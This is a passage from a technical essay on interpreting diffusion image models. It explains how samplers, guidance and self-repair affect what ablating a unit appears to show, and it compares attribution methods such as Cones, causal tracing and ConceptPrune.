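where $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise. The deterministic update has no noise term and no factor of 2. The stochastic sampler moves the state twice as far towards the clean prediction, which makes room for the noise it adds.

If both runs in a pair receive the same $z$, it drops out when we subtract one from the other. In the limit of small steps, a small change then follows

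$$\frac{d(\delta x)}{d\sigma} = \frac{2(1-J)\,\delta x}{\sigma}$$

which is the deterministic equation with twice the pull. For Gaussian data with standard deviation $s$, the retention is therefore the square of the deterministic factor:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

For $s=1$, a change in the state at $\sigma=3$ shrinks to 0.10 of its size by the finished image, compared with 0.32 under deterministic sampling. The stronger pull towards the clean prediction causes the extra shrinkage, while the noise itself cancels.

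But the factor of 2 also applies to the ablation. If ablating the unit shifts the clean prediction by a given amount, the immediate effect on the state is twice as large with the stochastic sampler. The final effect of an ablation can therefore be smaller or larger than with the deterministic sampler:

| Noise level | Retention, deterministic | Retention, stochastic | Final effect of the same ablation, stochastic divided by deterministic |
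|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.012 | 0.00016 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 2.0 |

These figures are for $s=1$ and small steps of equal size. A single-step ablation has the same effect under both samplers at $\sigma = \sqrt3\,s$. Fresh noise weakens the effect above that noise level and strengthens it below. The last step is an exception, because both samplers return the clean prediction there. So switching from a deterministic to a stochastic sampler can make a unit look more important at late steps and less important at early ones, even though the unit hasn't changed.

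Drawing separate later noise for the ablated and unablated runs would hide most early effects. Suppose an ablation shifts the state by 0.5 at $\sigma=3$, again with $s=1$. The finished number shifts by 0.05. If the two runs draw separate noise after that step, their results differ by chance with a standard deviation of 1.34. Averaging over about 720 pairs would bring the standard error down to 0.05, whereas one pair with shared noise gives the shift exactly.

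Data with separate groups behave somewhat differently, because a stochastic sampler's fresh noise can still move a state from one group's side to the other's. If the data are two equally common images, −1 and +1, the sign of the state already determines the outcome under a deterministic sampler. Under the stochastic sampler, a state $x$ at noise level $\sigma$ ends at +1 with probability $(1+\tanh(x/\sigma^2))/2$. A downward push of 0.1 at $\sigma=3$ then switches 0.5% of seeds from +1 to −1, compared with 1.3% under the deterministic sampler. At $\sigma=1$ the shares are nearly equal, at 2.2% for the stochastic sampler and 2.4% for the deterministic one.

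### Does added noise correct errors?

Karras and colleagues describe stochastic sampling as the deterministic path plus a second process that continually replaces some of the existing noise with new noise. This second process pushes the states towards the distribution they should have at the current noise level, which corrects errors from earlier steps. Ablating a unit introduces the same kind of error, so this correction can also erase the evidence that the unit mattered.

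The amount of added noise is adjustable through the rate of replacement $c$, with $c=0$ for deterministic sampling and $c=1$ for the stochastic update above. In the Gaussian case, the fraction of a change that remains is the deterministic factor raised to the power $1+c$. At $\sigma=3$ and $s=1$, a sampler with $c=0.5$ keeps 0.18 of a change, compared with 0.32 for deterministic sampling and 0.10 for the stochastic update.

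Editing an image by changing its noisy state shifts the distribution of edited states away from that of unedited states. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Blessing of Randomness* that, with an ideal denoiser, the KL divergence between these two distributions falls during stochastic sampling but stays constant during deterministic sampling.

If an ablation shifts every state by $\delta$ at noise level $\sigma$, the KL divergence between the original and shifted distributions is $\delta^2/(2(s^2+\sigma^2))$. With $s=1$ and $\sigma=3$, a deterministic run retains 0.32 of the shift, but the standard deviation of the states shrinks by the same factor, so the divergence stays the same. By this measure, a deterministic sampler doesn't correct the error at all, even though the images in each pair move closer together. In a stochastic run with the same $s$ and $\sigma$, the shift shrinks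 further, and the divergence falls to a tenth of its earlier value.

Nie and colleagues also tested the idea on editing tasks with Stable Diffusion 1.5. In inpainting, where the model fills in a missing part of a photograph, the stochastic sampler did better with 25 steps than the deterministic one with 100. It also did better at changing an image to fit a new prompt. The tests measure whether the results are realistic and respect the intended edit. In these two tasks the mask or new prompt applies throughout the run, so they don't show what happens to a change that the experimenter makes once and then withdraws, as in a single-step ablation.

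A technique from the same work is useful for paired ablations on real photographs. The experimenter adds noise to a photograph and solves for the random numbers that would make the stochastic sampler recover it exactly. The experimenter then reruns the sampler with the same numbers and the unit ablated, and compares the output with the original photograph.

In *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes* (2023), Xu, Deng and colleagues explain why stochastic samplers do worse than deterministic ones when there are few steps. Added noise reduces earlier errors, but approximating a noisy path with large steps introduces more new error. Their Restart sampler separates adding noise from denoising. It follows a deterministic path down to a low noise level, adds a large amount of noise at once, and follows the deterministic path down again, repeating this several times. In a test on 20-dimensional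 artificial data that measured the two kinds of error separately, Restart left less of the earlier error than either the deterministic or the stochastic sampler did for the same amount of new error.

Restart shows how strongly a sampler can select which effects survive. In one setting for CIFAR-10, it goes from a noise level of 0.06 back up to 0.30 ten times. In the Gaussian case with shared noise, each cycle multiplies a change by

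$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+0.06^2}{s^2+0.30^2}}$$

After ten cycles, 66% of an earlier change remains along a direction in which images vary with a standard deviation of 1, but less than 0.01% remains where the standard deviation is 0.1. A researcher could conclude that an early ablation affects only the broad composition, when the sampler has erased its effect on fine detail. Ablating a unit "at $\sigma=0.1$" is also ambiguous, since the sampler passes that level eleven times.

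Xu and colleagues' guarantee applies to whole collections of images. In their proof, they choose the noise in two runs to maximise the chance that both reach the same point. A paired ablation uses identical noise in both runs, so its two images may differ even when the theorem holds.

The best amount of noise to add during sampling depends on the model. When Karras and colleagues trained an improved model on CIFAR-10, any added noise made its images worse, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance. On ImageNet photographs at 64×64 pixels, some noise still helped their improved model, but the best amount was lower than for an older model. Too much noise gradually removed detail and oversaturated the colours. Researchers who tune the sampler for image quality will therefore add different amounts of noise for different models, and this difference alone can make the same kind of unit appear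 to have different effects.

### Newer tests of added noise

A more direct test follows a single change to the end of the run. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stochastic Diversity Windows* with diffusion models that plan robot movements. They redrew the fresh noise at one step, kept all other noise the same, and compared the change in the model's next prediction with the change in the final plan. The ratio of these two changes is similar to retention, except that it starts from the next prediction instead of the state.

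The ratio varied widely across five combinations of model, sampler and task. Some changes grew, some shrank, and others almost disappeared, although every sampler added noise. Redrawing the noise changed the result most at early steps in maze navigation and motion planning, but at late steps in a pushing task. This pattern partly reflects how much noise the sampler adds at each step, and redrawing noise is not the same as ablating a unit. Even so, the results are evidence against assuming that a stochastic sampler always corrects changes.

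The width of the sensitive period also varied by seed. In the maze, it varied more between runs of the same task than between tasks, but the reverse was true in motion planning. A time profile from one seed could therefore be a poor predictor of the profiles from other seeds.

In discrete diffusion models, which change symbols such as words or image codes instead of adding Gaussian noise, the type of randomness affects whether later steps can correct an earlier change. *On the Error-Correcting Effects of Stochasticity in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) proves that random transitions can reduce the KL divergence caused by earlier errors. Models that fill in masked symbols usually can't revise a symbol after filling it in. If an ablation changes a symbol that can't be revised, the change stays in the output, however random the later choices are.

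### Guidance can cancel a unit's effect

If an intervention shifts the prompted prediction by $d_p$ and the unprompted one by $d_u$, the guided prediction shifts by

$$\Delta D_{\text{guided}} = w\,d_p-(w-1)\,d_u$$

where $w$ is the guidance strength. The minus sign explains a result from Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, who added sparse features to the activations of SDXL. When they added a "tiger texture" feature in both runs, the texture did not appear, even at twice the strength they used in the other conditions. Adding it only in the prompted run worked, and adding it there while subtracting it from the unprompted run worked best.

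Suppose the feature at ordinary strength shifts either prediction by $d$. With $w=5$, the guided prediction shifts by only $2d$ when the feature is added at double strength in both runs, compared with $5d$ when it is added at ordinary strength in the prompted run alone and $9d$ when it is added at ordinary strength with opposite signs in the two runs. The formula predicts no guided shift if the unprompted shift is 25% larger than the prompted one, and a reversed shift if it is larger still. The unprompted shift could be larger if the feature competes with less other content when there is no prompt, but someone would have to measure the two shifts separately to confirm it.

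Ablation has the same problem in a less obvious form. A unit that responds to dogs may be active only in the run with the prompt "a dog". Ablating it in both runs then changes only the prompted prediction, and guidance multiplies that change by 5. A unit for general image texture may contribute equally to both predictions, so ablating it shifts both by the same amount, and guidance does not multiply the shift. If ablating either unit changes the prompted prediction by the same amount, the dog unit appears five times as important. Units that respond to the prompt therefore rank higher under strong guidance.

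Guidance also interacts with the seed. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) notes that some starting noises produce images that match the prompt even under weak guidance, while others produce images that drift from it under strong guidance. An ablation might easily remove an object from the images that drift but hardly affect it in the images that match. An experimenter testing whether guidance changes a unit's effect should therefore use the same seeds at every guidance strength.

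### Which settings to report

A report of a unit's effect should give the sampler's settings as well as its name, because the same name can cover both deterministic and stochastic sampling. In the version of DDIM that Nie and colleagues use, a parameter $\eta$ sets the added noise, with $\eta=0$ for deterministic sampling and $\eta=1$ for DDPM, the usual stochastic sampler. The report should include this parameter or its equivalent, any limits on the noise levels at which the sampler adds noise, and the number and spacing of the steps. It should also give the guidance strength, which of the two runs the experimenter altered, the noise levels of the intervention, and the value the unit was forced to. Finally, it should state the number of seeds, whether the pairs shared all their noise, and how many images changed in each direction.

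A complete result might read: "We set the unit to zero in the prompted run only, from $\sigma=3$ to $\sigma=1$, using 50-step DDIM with $\eta=0$, the model's default step spacing and guidance strength 5. Over 100 seeds with all noise shared, the dog disappeared from 15 images and appeared in 5."

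## When an ablation changes nothing, what has happened?

Suppose ablating the unit in that last example had left the dog in all 100 images. The unit might have nothing to do with dogs, but there are four other explanations. Other parts of the network could have compensated within the same pass (self-repair). Information about the dog could have reached the output by a route that avoids the unit (bypass). Later denoising steps could have undone the change (self-correction). Or the images could have changed in ways that counting dogs doesn't detect.

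| Explanation | Clean prediction at the ablated step | Finished image | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant unit | Unchanged | Unchanged | Insert the unit, and ablate it together with other candidates: still no effect |
| Self-repair | Little changed | Little changed | Hold later layers at their normal activations: the change appears |
| Bypass | Little changed | Little changed | Block the other route as well: the change appears |
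| Self-correction | Changed | Little changed | Compare the two runs step by step: the difference shrinks |
| Insensitive measure | Usually changed | Changed | Compare the two images in each pair directly |

The easiest check is to compare the finished images in each pair. If they differ, the ablation had an effect that the outcome measure didn't capture. If they don't, the experimenter can compare the clean predictions at the first ablated step, where both runs still have the same input. A difference that appears there and fades later is self-correction. If the predictions don't differ either, only further interventions inside the network can separate the remaining explanations. Several explanations can be true at once.

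The experiment may also be too small. If none of 100 images changed, the unit could still affect up to about 3% of images.

### Self-repair in language models

The idea of self-repair comes mainly from research on language models, which predict the next word of a text. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the predicted word, with all other layers held at their normal values. The total effect is how much that score falls when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond.

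For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though the ablation should also disrupt later layers that rely on that layer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the right word. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Some later layers that normally lower the predicted word's score also lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

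A simple model shows how each response can hide an ablation. Let a component $x$ normally carry a signal $u$, and let the output be $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $f$ is the response of later layers:

$$f = -x \;\;\text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x=u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \;\;\text{(self-repair)}$$

Setting $x$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged under both erasure and self-repair, but the signal reaches the output only under self-repair.

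An experimenter could test for self-repair in a denoiser by ablating a unit while holding a later layer at its normal activations. If the clean prediction changes more than it does when that layer's activations can change, the layer was compensating for the ablation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a way to find backup components in language models by first removing the main components, then measuring which previously unimportant ones have become important.

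An ablation can also change nothing even though no other part of the model reacts to it. Suppose a later layer draws a dog whenever two units add up to more than 0.5, and each unit is 1 for dogs and 0 otherwise. Ablating either unit leaves a sum of 1, so the dog stays. Setting either unit to 1 in a picture without a dog makes a dog appear. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that this can happen in a more general model. An insertion test can therefore reveal a unit that seems irrelevant when ablated alone.

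Attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, may share work in this way in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) examines cases in which one concept in a prompt crowds out another. Ablating groups of heads during the early steps rarely fixed this, even with larger groups. The same method did reduce the copying of memorised training images, so the ablations were strong enough to have an effect. The paper's interpretation, that many heads contribute to the imbalance, is plausible, but the test doesn't show whether the remaining heads changed their activity.

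### Repair, or the release of a counterweight?

Some apparent repair may come from parts that were already opposing the ablated unit. Suppose a unit adds 10 points to the score of the right answer. In one network, a backup adds nothing until the unit is ablated, then adds 6 points. In another, a counterweight subtracts 0.6 points for every point the unit adds. Ablating the unit lowers the score by 4 in both networks, from 10 to 6 in the first and from 4 to 0 in the second.

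An experimenter who knows that the unit writes 10 points would see 6 points of apparent repair in both networks. But in the second network, the unit's net contribution was only 4 points before the ablation, so the ablation measured it correctly. Partial ablation can distinguish the two cases. Halving the unit's activation changes the counterweight's contribution from −6 to −3, while a backup that activates only when the unit fails completely contributes nothing.

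Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, applied this idea to four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The team varied the activation of these neurons by a dose $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$ a neuron has its normal activation, at $\lambda=-1$ it has its activation on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and $\lambda=0$ is halfway between. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of other components to the right verdict, and fitted

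$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ doesn't depend on the dose and $\gamma_r$ is the strength of the response. A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the component is a counterweight. Of 81 components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the responses at two intermediate doses, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A backup that switches on only after a failure would instead give a flat line with a bend.

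Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that was already present. This is convincing for many of the components they tested and fits the weaker downward push that McGrath and colleagues found, but it's less convincing as a complete explanation. They chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, and tested only one task at one position in the text. In a separate test on GPT-2 Small, three of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach didn't follow the law.

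Both studies examine single passes through language models, so they are not evidence that image denoisers repair themselves or that later denoising steps correct a change. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) reports a similar recovery in some models that make predictions from tables of data, where performance sometimes drops right after an ablated layer and recovers by the final prediction. In one of these models, however, ablating early layers usually had lasting effects.

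### Routes around the ablated unit

In a U-Net, skip connections carry activations past the network's narrowest point, so an ablation there doesn't block them. This kind of bypass doesn't require any part of the network to respond to the ablation.

Tinaz and colleagues suggested this explanation when they needed very strong feature edits to move objects in the early window. They hypothesised that information bypassed the edit through the skip connections and through the unprompted run that guidance uses. They didn't report an experiment that blocks either route.

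The high edit strength is weak evidence for bypass, because a strong edit might be needed for other reasons. Skip connections are also active at every step, so they alone don't explain why one window would need a stronger edit than another.

There is also reason to doubt the other route, because leaving the unprompted run unedited should strengthen the edit at that step. Guidance multiplies the effect of an edit made only in the prompted run, as with Surkov and colleagues' tiger texture.

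To test the skip connections, an experimenter could run the denoiser on the same noisy state with a prompt that doesn't mention a dog, save the skip-connection activations, and substitute them into a run with the dog prompt. If the dog disappears only when the unit is also ablated, then either the route through the unit or the one through the skip connections was enough to produce it. Skip connections that branch off before the unit can't have reacted to the ablation in that pass, so their contribution is bypass rather than self-repair.

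Tinaz and colleagues expect diffusion transformers to solve the leakage problem. Transformers often lack long skip connections, but each layer normally adds its output to a running total, which still carries information past any single layer.

### A changed prediction with no visible result

Self-correction between denoising steps can hide the effect of an ablation that clearly altered the clean prediction. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) measured something similar in *ReState* while removing objects from photographs, though they edited attention and the clean prediction rather than units. In a 50-step run of SDXL, a change at the first step survived to the output with a slope of 0.30, so most of it disappeared.

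Not every null result is self-correction. The team also tested SDXL-Turbo, a distilled model that they ran in four steps. At the first step only, they stopped the network from attending to the object's area, which had no significant effect on whether the object disappeared ($p=0.27$). Moving the clean prediction towards the background by the same distance did have an effect. Changes at the first step typically grew in this model, with a slope of 1.38, so the attention edit probably didn't fail because its effect faded. More likely, it moved the prediction in a direction that didn't remove the object.

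Random changes of the same size also had no significant effect on removal. But the score measured only how far the masked area moved from the original object towards the true background. A random change could have altered the image in some other way without affecting the score.

### Removing attention sinks from Stable Diffusion 3

*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (Wu and Summa, 2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a null result, even with careful controls. An attention sink is a token, such as a piece of the prompt, that receives an unusually large share of a network's attention. Wu and Summa identified the strongest sinks in Stable Diffusion 3 separately for each attention head and denoising step. At layer 12, the strongest sink received about 9.5% of the attention. Almost all the sinks were text tokens.

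The researchers blocked attention to the sinks and compared images generated from the same seeds. Their main measure was a CLIP score for how well the image matches the prompt. The score was 0.3288 with no intervention, 0.3294 when they blocked attention to the sinks during the first fifth of the steps, 0.3286 for the middle fifth, 0.3290 for the last fifth and 0.3281 for the whole run.

These figures come from only 32 prompts. Wu and Summa treat changes below 0.002 as practically equivalent. For removal throughout the run, their $p$-value of 0.72 implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.005 to +0.003, which is too wide to establish equivalence. Their main experiment used 553 prompts and gave an interval of −0.0017 to +0.0007, so the null result for removal throughout the run is solid. They report no intervals for the three shorter windows, so the null result for any particular stage is tentative.

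The individual images did change. Removing one sink per head at layer 12 gave an average perceptual distance (LPIPS) of 0.19 from the original images, and removing five gave 0.31. In the paper's examples, the layout, viewpoint and style change while the requested subject remains. The images as a group also seem to have changed. The Fréchet inception distance was 432 between the original and altered sets and 115 between two sets that differed only in their seeds, although the two comparisons used different numbers of images.

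The main explanation is therefore that the CLIP score doesn't capture these changes. The sinks affect the image, even if it matches the prompt equally well without them. Removing one sink per head also caused no clear loss on two other measures, one of human preference and one of answers to questions about the image. But when the researchers masked 50 tokens, one preference score fell by 0.020 more for sinks than for random tokens, while the CLIP score showed no significant change.

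It's still unclear why the images continue to match the prompt. The controls narrow down the possibilities:

- **Failed intervention.** Attention to the sinks fell below 0.001%, and installing the code without activating it gave identical images. So the intervention worked, and the software didn't cause the changes.
- **Self-repair.** Removing sinks from layers 6, 12 and 18 together didn't lower the CLIP score either. This is evidence against compensation among those three layers, but other layers could still compensate.
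- **Bypass.** The prompt can still reach the image through other tokens and layers. Blocking a sink also redistributes its share of attention automatically. If it held 9.5%, the weights of the remaining tokens grow by about 10%.
- **Self-correction.** Later steps with intact sinks can't explain the result for removal throughout the run, because there were none. Other layers could still have corrected the match to the prompt as the run continued. To test this, the researchers would need to compare the clean predictions right after the first ablated step.

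Wu and Summa limit their conclusion about removing sinks to prompt match and preference scores, and the evidence supports it. It would be wrong to conclude that removing sinks has no effect on the image.

They also say the visual changes are specific to sinks, because masking sinks changed the images about six times as much as masking the same number of random tokens (0.347 against 0.053). But masking sinks probably also removed more attention, which could explain the larger change by itself. The sequence has more than 4,200 tokens, so an average token receives less than 0.024% of the attention, several hundred times less than a strong sink.

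### When the damage isn't the unit's function

Conversely, damage from an ablation is not always evidence of what the unit does. The ablation can create activations that never occur in normal use, and later layers may respond to them in unusual ways.

Setting a unit to zero is not always a neutral choice. On the dose scale of Ahmad and colleagues, forcing a neuron to the value $v$ gives a dose of

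$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of its activations on the two matching statements and $\Delta$ is the activation on the other statement minus the activation on the current one. If the neuron is at 5 for a true statement and 3 for its false partner, setting it to zero gives a dose of −4 on the true statement and +4 on the false one. The "ablation" reverses the signal in one case and strengthens it in the other, and both doses are far outside the normal range of −1 to 1.

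Even a value that is normal for one unit can be abnormal in combination with others. Suppose units $a$ and $b$ always have nearly the same activation, anywhere from 0 to 5, and a later unit computes $\max(0,\,b-a-2)$. The later unit is normally silent. If $b$ is 5 and an experimenter sets $a$ to zero, the later unit's activation rises to 3 and it might draw a grey patch. The experimenter could conclude that $a$ prevents grey patches, although the patch appears only because $a$ and $b$ now differ by more than they do in any normal image. Setting $a$ to an average value of 2.5 instead still activates the later unit, at 0.5.

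In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such cases pernicious because the intervention activates hidden pathways. Other abnormal activations are harmless, for example when the next layer's weights cancel them out. The team found that three common intervention methods all moved activations away from their normal distribution. This doesn't invalidate the methods, because whether the shift matters depends on the claim the researcher wants to test.

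A hidden pathway can even produce the result the researcher expected, which makes the error hard to notice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting this by giving a model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts. Because the researchers know which pathways they added, they can check whether a method identifies the misleading interventions.

In a diffusion model, the damage from an ablation can continue after the unit is active again, because the next step may start from a state unlike any in a normal run. As with other large changes, the later steps may then produce a good picture of something else, which hides the damage.

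Reducing the unit's activation gradually helps identify such cases. If the object fades while the activations stay within their normal range, the unit probably supports it. If the image doesn't change until the activations leave that range and then suddenly breaks down, damage is more likely. Ablating other units with an equally large effect on the layer's activations provides a second check. If they all produce the same blur or grey patches, these defects are weak evidence of any one unit's function.

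## How do existing attribution methods handle the denoising steps?

Ablating every part of a diffusion model in turn would require generating a full set of images for each part. Attribution methods reduce this work by scoring each part, so that researchers need to test only the parts that score highest. In a diffusion model, the meaning of a score depends on which parts the method scores, which denoising steps it covers, how it combines them, and whether anyone checks the result on finished images.

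### Averaging over noise levels

The simplest way to handle the denoising steps is to average over them. *Cones* (Liu, Feng et al., 2023) does this to make Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a particular subject, such as one specific cat, from a few photographs. Each "concept neuron" it scores is a single weight in an attention layer, not a unit.

Their loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the denoiser recovers the photographs from noisy copies at random timesteps. A second term preserves what the model knows about other subjects of the same kind. If a weight $\theta$ shrinks slightly to $\alpha\theta$, the loss becomes approximately

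$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta}$$

Shrinking a weight $\theta$ lowers the loss if $\theta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta$ is positive. This test is only reliable for small changes, but Liu and colleagues wanted to set weights to zero, so they added up this product at several values of each weight and selected the weights whose total exceeded a threshold.

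Switching off the weights that Cones selects made the model draw the subject, whereas switching off a GAN's units for an object removed the object. The selected weights therefore hinder the subject, and they probably do not encode it in any ordinary sense. The photographs determine which weights to switch off, so the selection as a whole can carry information about the cat even if no single weight is related to cats.

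Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, applied nearly the same formula to concepts that the model already knows. If $J$ measures how well the model generates a concept, the score of a weight $w$ is

$$w\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w} \approx J(\text{with } w) - J(\text{with } w=0)$$

The alternative was to ablate many random sets of weights and fit a linear model to the results. Earlier work on image classifiers needed 100,000 such trials to examine a single prediction, and each trial takes much longer in a model that generates step by step.

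Nguyen and colleagues used two versions of $J$, one for erasing a concept and one for amplifying it:

$$J_{\text{erase}} = \mathbb{E}\,\|F(x_t,c_b,t)-F(x_t,c,t)\|^2, \qquad J_{\text{amplify}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-F(x_t,c,t)\|^2$$

Here $F$ is the model's noise estimate, $\epsilon$ is the true noise, $c$ is a prompt for the concept and $c_b$ is a neutral prompt, such as an empty one. The first objective measures how much the prompt changes the estimate, which is the difference that guidance scales up. To erase a concept, the method sets the weights with the highest scores to zero. To amplify it, the method removes the weights with the most negative scores, which the paper describes as components that suppress the concept.

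They present these suppressing components as new, but Cones had already selected weights of this kind. The amplification objective $J$ is the negative of a denoising loss, so a negative $w\,\partial J/\partial w$ is equivalent to the Cones condition of a positive $\theta\,\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta$, except that the Cones loss $\mathcal{L}$ has a second term.

Nguyen and colleagues checked finished images with an image classifier. After they erased English springer spaniels from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the classifier recognised the breed in 1.4% of the images that should have shown it, down from 93.8%. Its accuracy on other classes fell from 76.4% to 71.9%. Erasing garbage trucks lowered accuracy on other classes more, from 77.4% to 63.7%. These drops are hard to reconcile with their hypothesis that removing a small set of weights can erase a concept and leave the others unaffected.

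Both methods compute gradients through a single pass of the denoiser on noised images, without running a sampler. A weight that scores +3 at half the timesteps and −3 at the other half averages zero, the same as an irrelevant weight. The average also gives the steps the wrong importance, because it leaves out the size of each step and the matrices of all later steps. By the first-order rule, a shift's effect on the finished image depends on both. The classifier results are therefore good evidence that removing the selected weights together erases the concept, but not that the scores rank individual weights by their effect on the image.

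### One intervention at every step

Other methods intervene during generation and score the finished image directly. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing, a technique from research on language models, to Stable Diffusion. They first generate an image from a prompt $c$, such as "a dog in the style of Van Gogh". In a second run, they add noise to the vector that represents "Van Gogh", which makes the model lose the style. The third run keeps the corrupted prompt but restores one layer's activations to their clean values at every denoising step. The score of layer $a$ is the resulting change in the CLIP score for the original prompt:

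$$\left|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored}}(a),\,c) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}},\,c)\,\right|$$

Many layers of the U-Net could restore part of the image, and the important layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer, for example, mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors, only one layer mattered, and it was the same layer for all four attributes.

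The restored activations may contain more than the layer's own contribution. If they come from a complete clean run, then from the second step onwards they reflect an image that every layer has helped to form. Copying them would bring parts of that image into the corrupted run, and the score would attribute to the copied layer effects that other layers had at earlier steps. This could also explain why restoring certain layers still produced an image close to the original when Basu and colleagues corrupted the representation of the whole prompt.

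Causal tracing also transferred poorly to newer models. In a follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), several of the same researchers found no single decisive layer in the text encoders of SDXL or DeepFloyd, another text-to-image model. In DeepFloyd, no U-Net layer had a strong effect either.

They replaced causal tracing with LocoGen, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest. To find the layers that control an artist's style, most layers receive a prompt that names the artist, while $m$ neighbouring layers receive one that asks only for a painting. For styles and objects, LocoGen selects the starting layer

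$$j^* = \arg\min_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{CLIP}\big(T_i,\,I_i^{(j)}\big)$$

where $T_i$ is the original prompt and $I_i^{(j)}$ is the finished image when the altered layers start at $j$. Testing only neighbouring layers makes the search feasible. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which gives 66 groups of five neighbours but more than 12 million groups of any five.

In SDXL, three layers starting at layer 45 controlled style and five starting at layer 15 controlled objects. In DeepFloyd, the controlling layers depended on the prompt. Layers starting at layer 6 controlled who appeared as the British monarch, while layers starting at layer 12 controlled who appeared as the US president.

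Scores computed on finished images include the effect of later steps on a change, which the gradient scores leave out. But neither method shows when a layer matters, because both intervene at every step. The prompt-switching experiments suggest that changing the prompt at late steps has little effect on style, but they changed it for every layer at once.

### Choosing weights early and removing them throughout

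Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024), in *ConceptPrune*, did compute a separate score at each step. They studied the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which process each image position separately. In such a layer, a matrix $W$ turns the activations $h$ of the hidden units into the layer's output. The score of the weight from unit $j$ to output $i$ at step $t$ is

$$S_t[i,j] = |W_{ij}|\;\|h_{j,t}\|_2$$

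where the norm runs over all prompts and image positions. The team computed the scores for prompts with the concept ("a cat in Van Gogh style") and without it ("a cat"), using the same noise seed. They selected a weight if it was among the top $k$% of weights feeding the same output for the concept prompts and also scored higher for those prompts than for the plain ones. Since $|W_{ij}|$ is the same in both cases, the second condition depends only on whether unit $j$ is more active when the prompt includes the concept. The score therefore rests on a correlation between activity and concept, unlike the gradient scores, which estimate what happens if the weight changes.

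If $M_t$ marks the weights that the method selects at step $t$, the edited matrix is

$$\hat W = W \odot \neg\,(M_1 \lor M_2 \lor \cdots \lor M_{\hat t})$$

with the steps numbered from the start of generation. A weight selected at any one of the first $\hat t$ steps is removed from the model. This rule treats a weight selected once like one selected every time. If each step selects 1% of a layer's weights, ten steps remove 1% when the selections are identical and 9.6% when they are independent.

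Using the first 10 of 50 steps was enough for most concepts. Chavhan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generates styles and objects early and adds fine detail later. The experiment doesn't test that explanation directly, because the edited weights are removed for all 50 steps. Early activations may be enough to identify the weights that matter for Van Gogh, even if those weights have much of their effect later. Early steps could also give a cleaner comparison, because the two runs still have similar image states. At a late step, a unit may be responding to brushstrokes that are already there.

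The edits remove concepts from finished images, but some more completely than others. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, ConceptPrune left recognisable English springers in 1.0% of images, churches in 21.0% and petrol pumps in 36.8%.

*Dominant vs. Dominated*, by contrast, ablated heads only at the early steps, so its result applies to that part of the run. The ablations usually failed to bring back the crowded-out concept. Heads left intact at later steps could explain this, as could other heads at the same step.

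### From a score for the whole run to a graph for one step

By contrast, *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) explains the activation of one feature at one denoising step by tracing it back to earlier features in the same pass. The table compares this method with the older scoring methods.

| Method | What it scores | Steps it uses | How it combines them | Check on finished images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
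| Cones (Liu and colleagues) | Attention weights | Random noise levels | Average loss | The subject appears when the weights are off |
| Component attribution (Nguyen and colleagues) | Individual weights | Random noise levels | Average objective | Classifier accuracy after removal |
| Causal tracing (Basu and colleagues) | Single layers | All | One intervention throughout | The score comes from the finished image |
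| LocoGen (Basu and colleagues) | Groups of cross-attention layers | All | One intervention throughout | The score comes from the finished image |
| ConceptPrune (Chavhan and colleagues) | Feed-forward weights | Usually the first 10 of 50 | Every weight selected at least once | Yes, with the weights missing at all steps |
| DifFRACT (Mazur and colleagues) | Sources of one feature's activation | One | Not at all; each step has its own graph | Separate interventions on chosen features |

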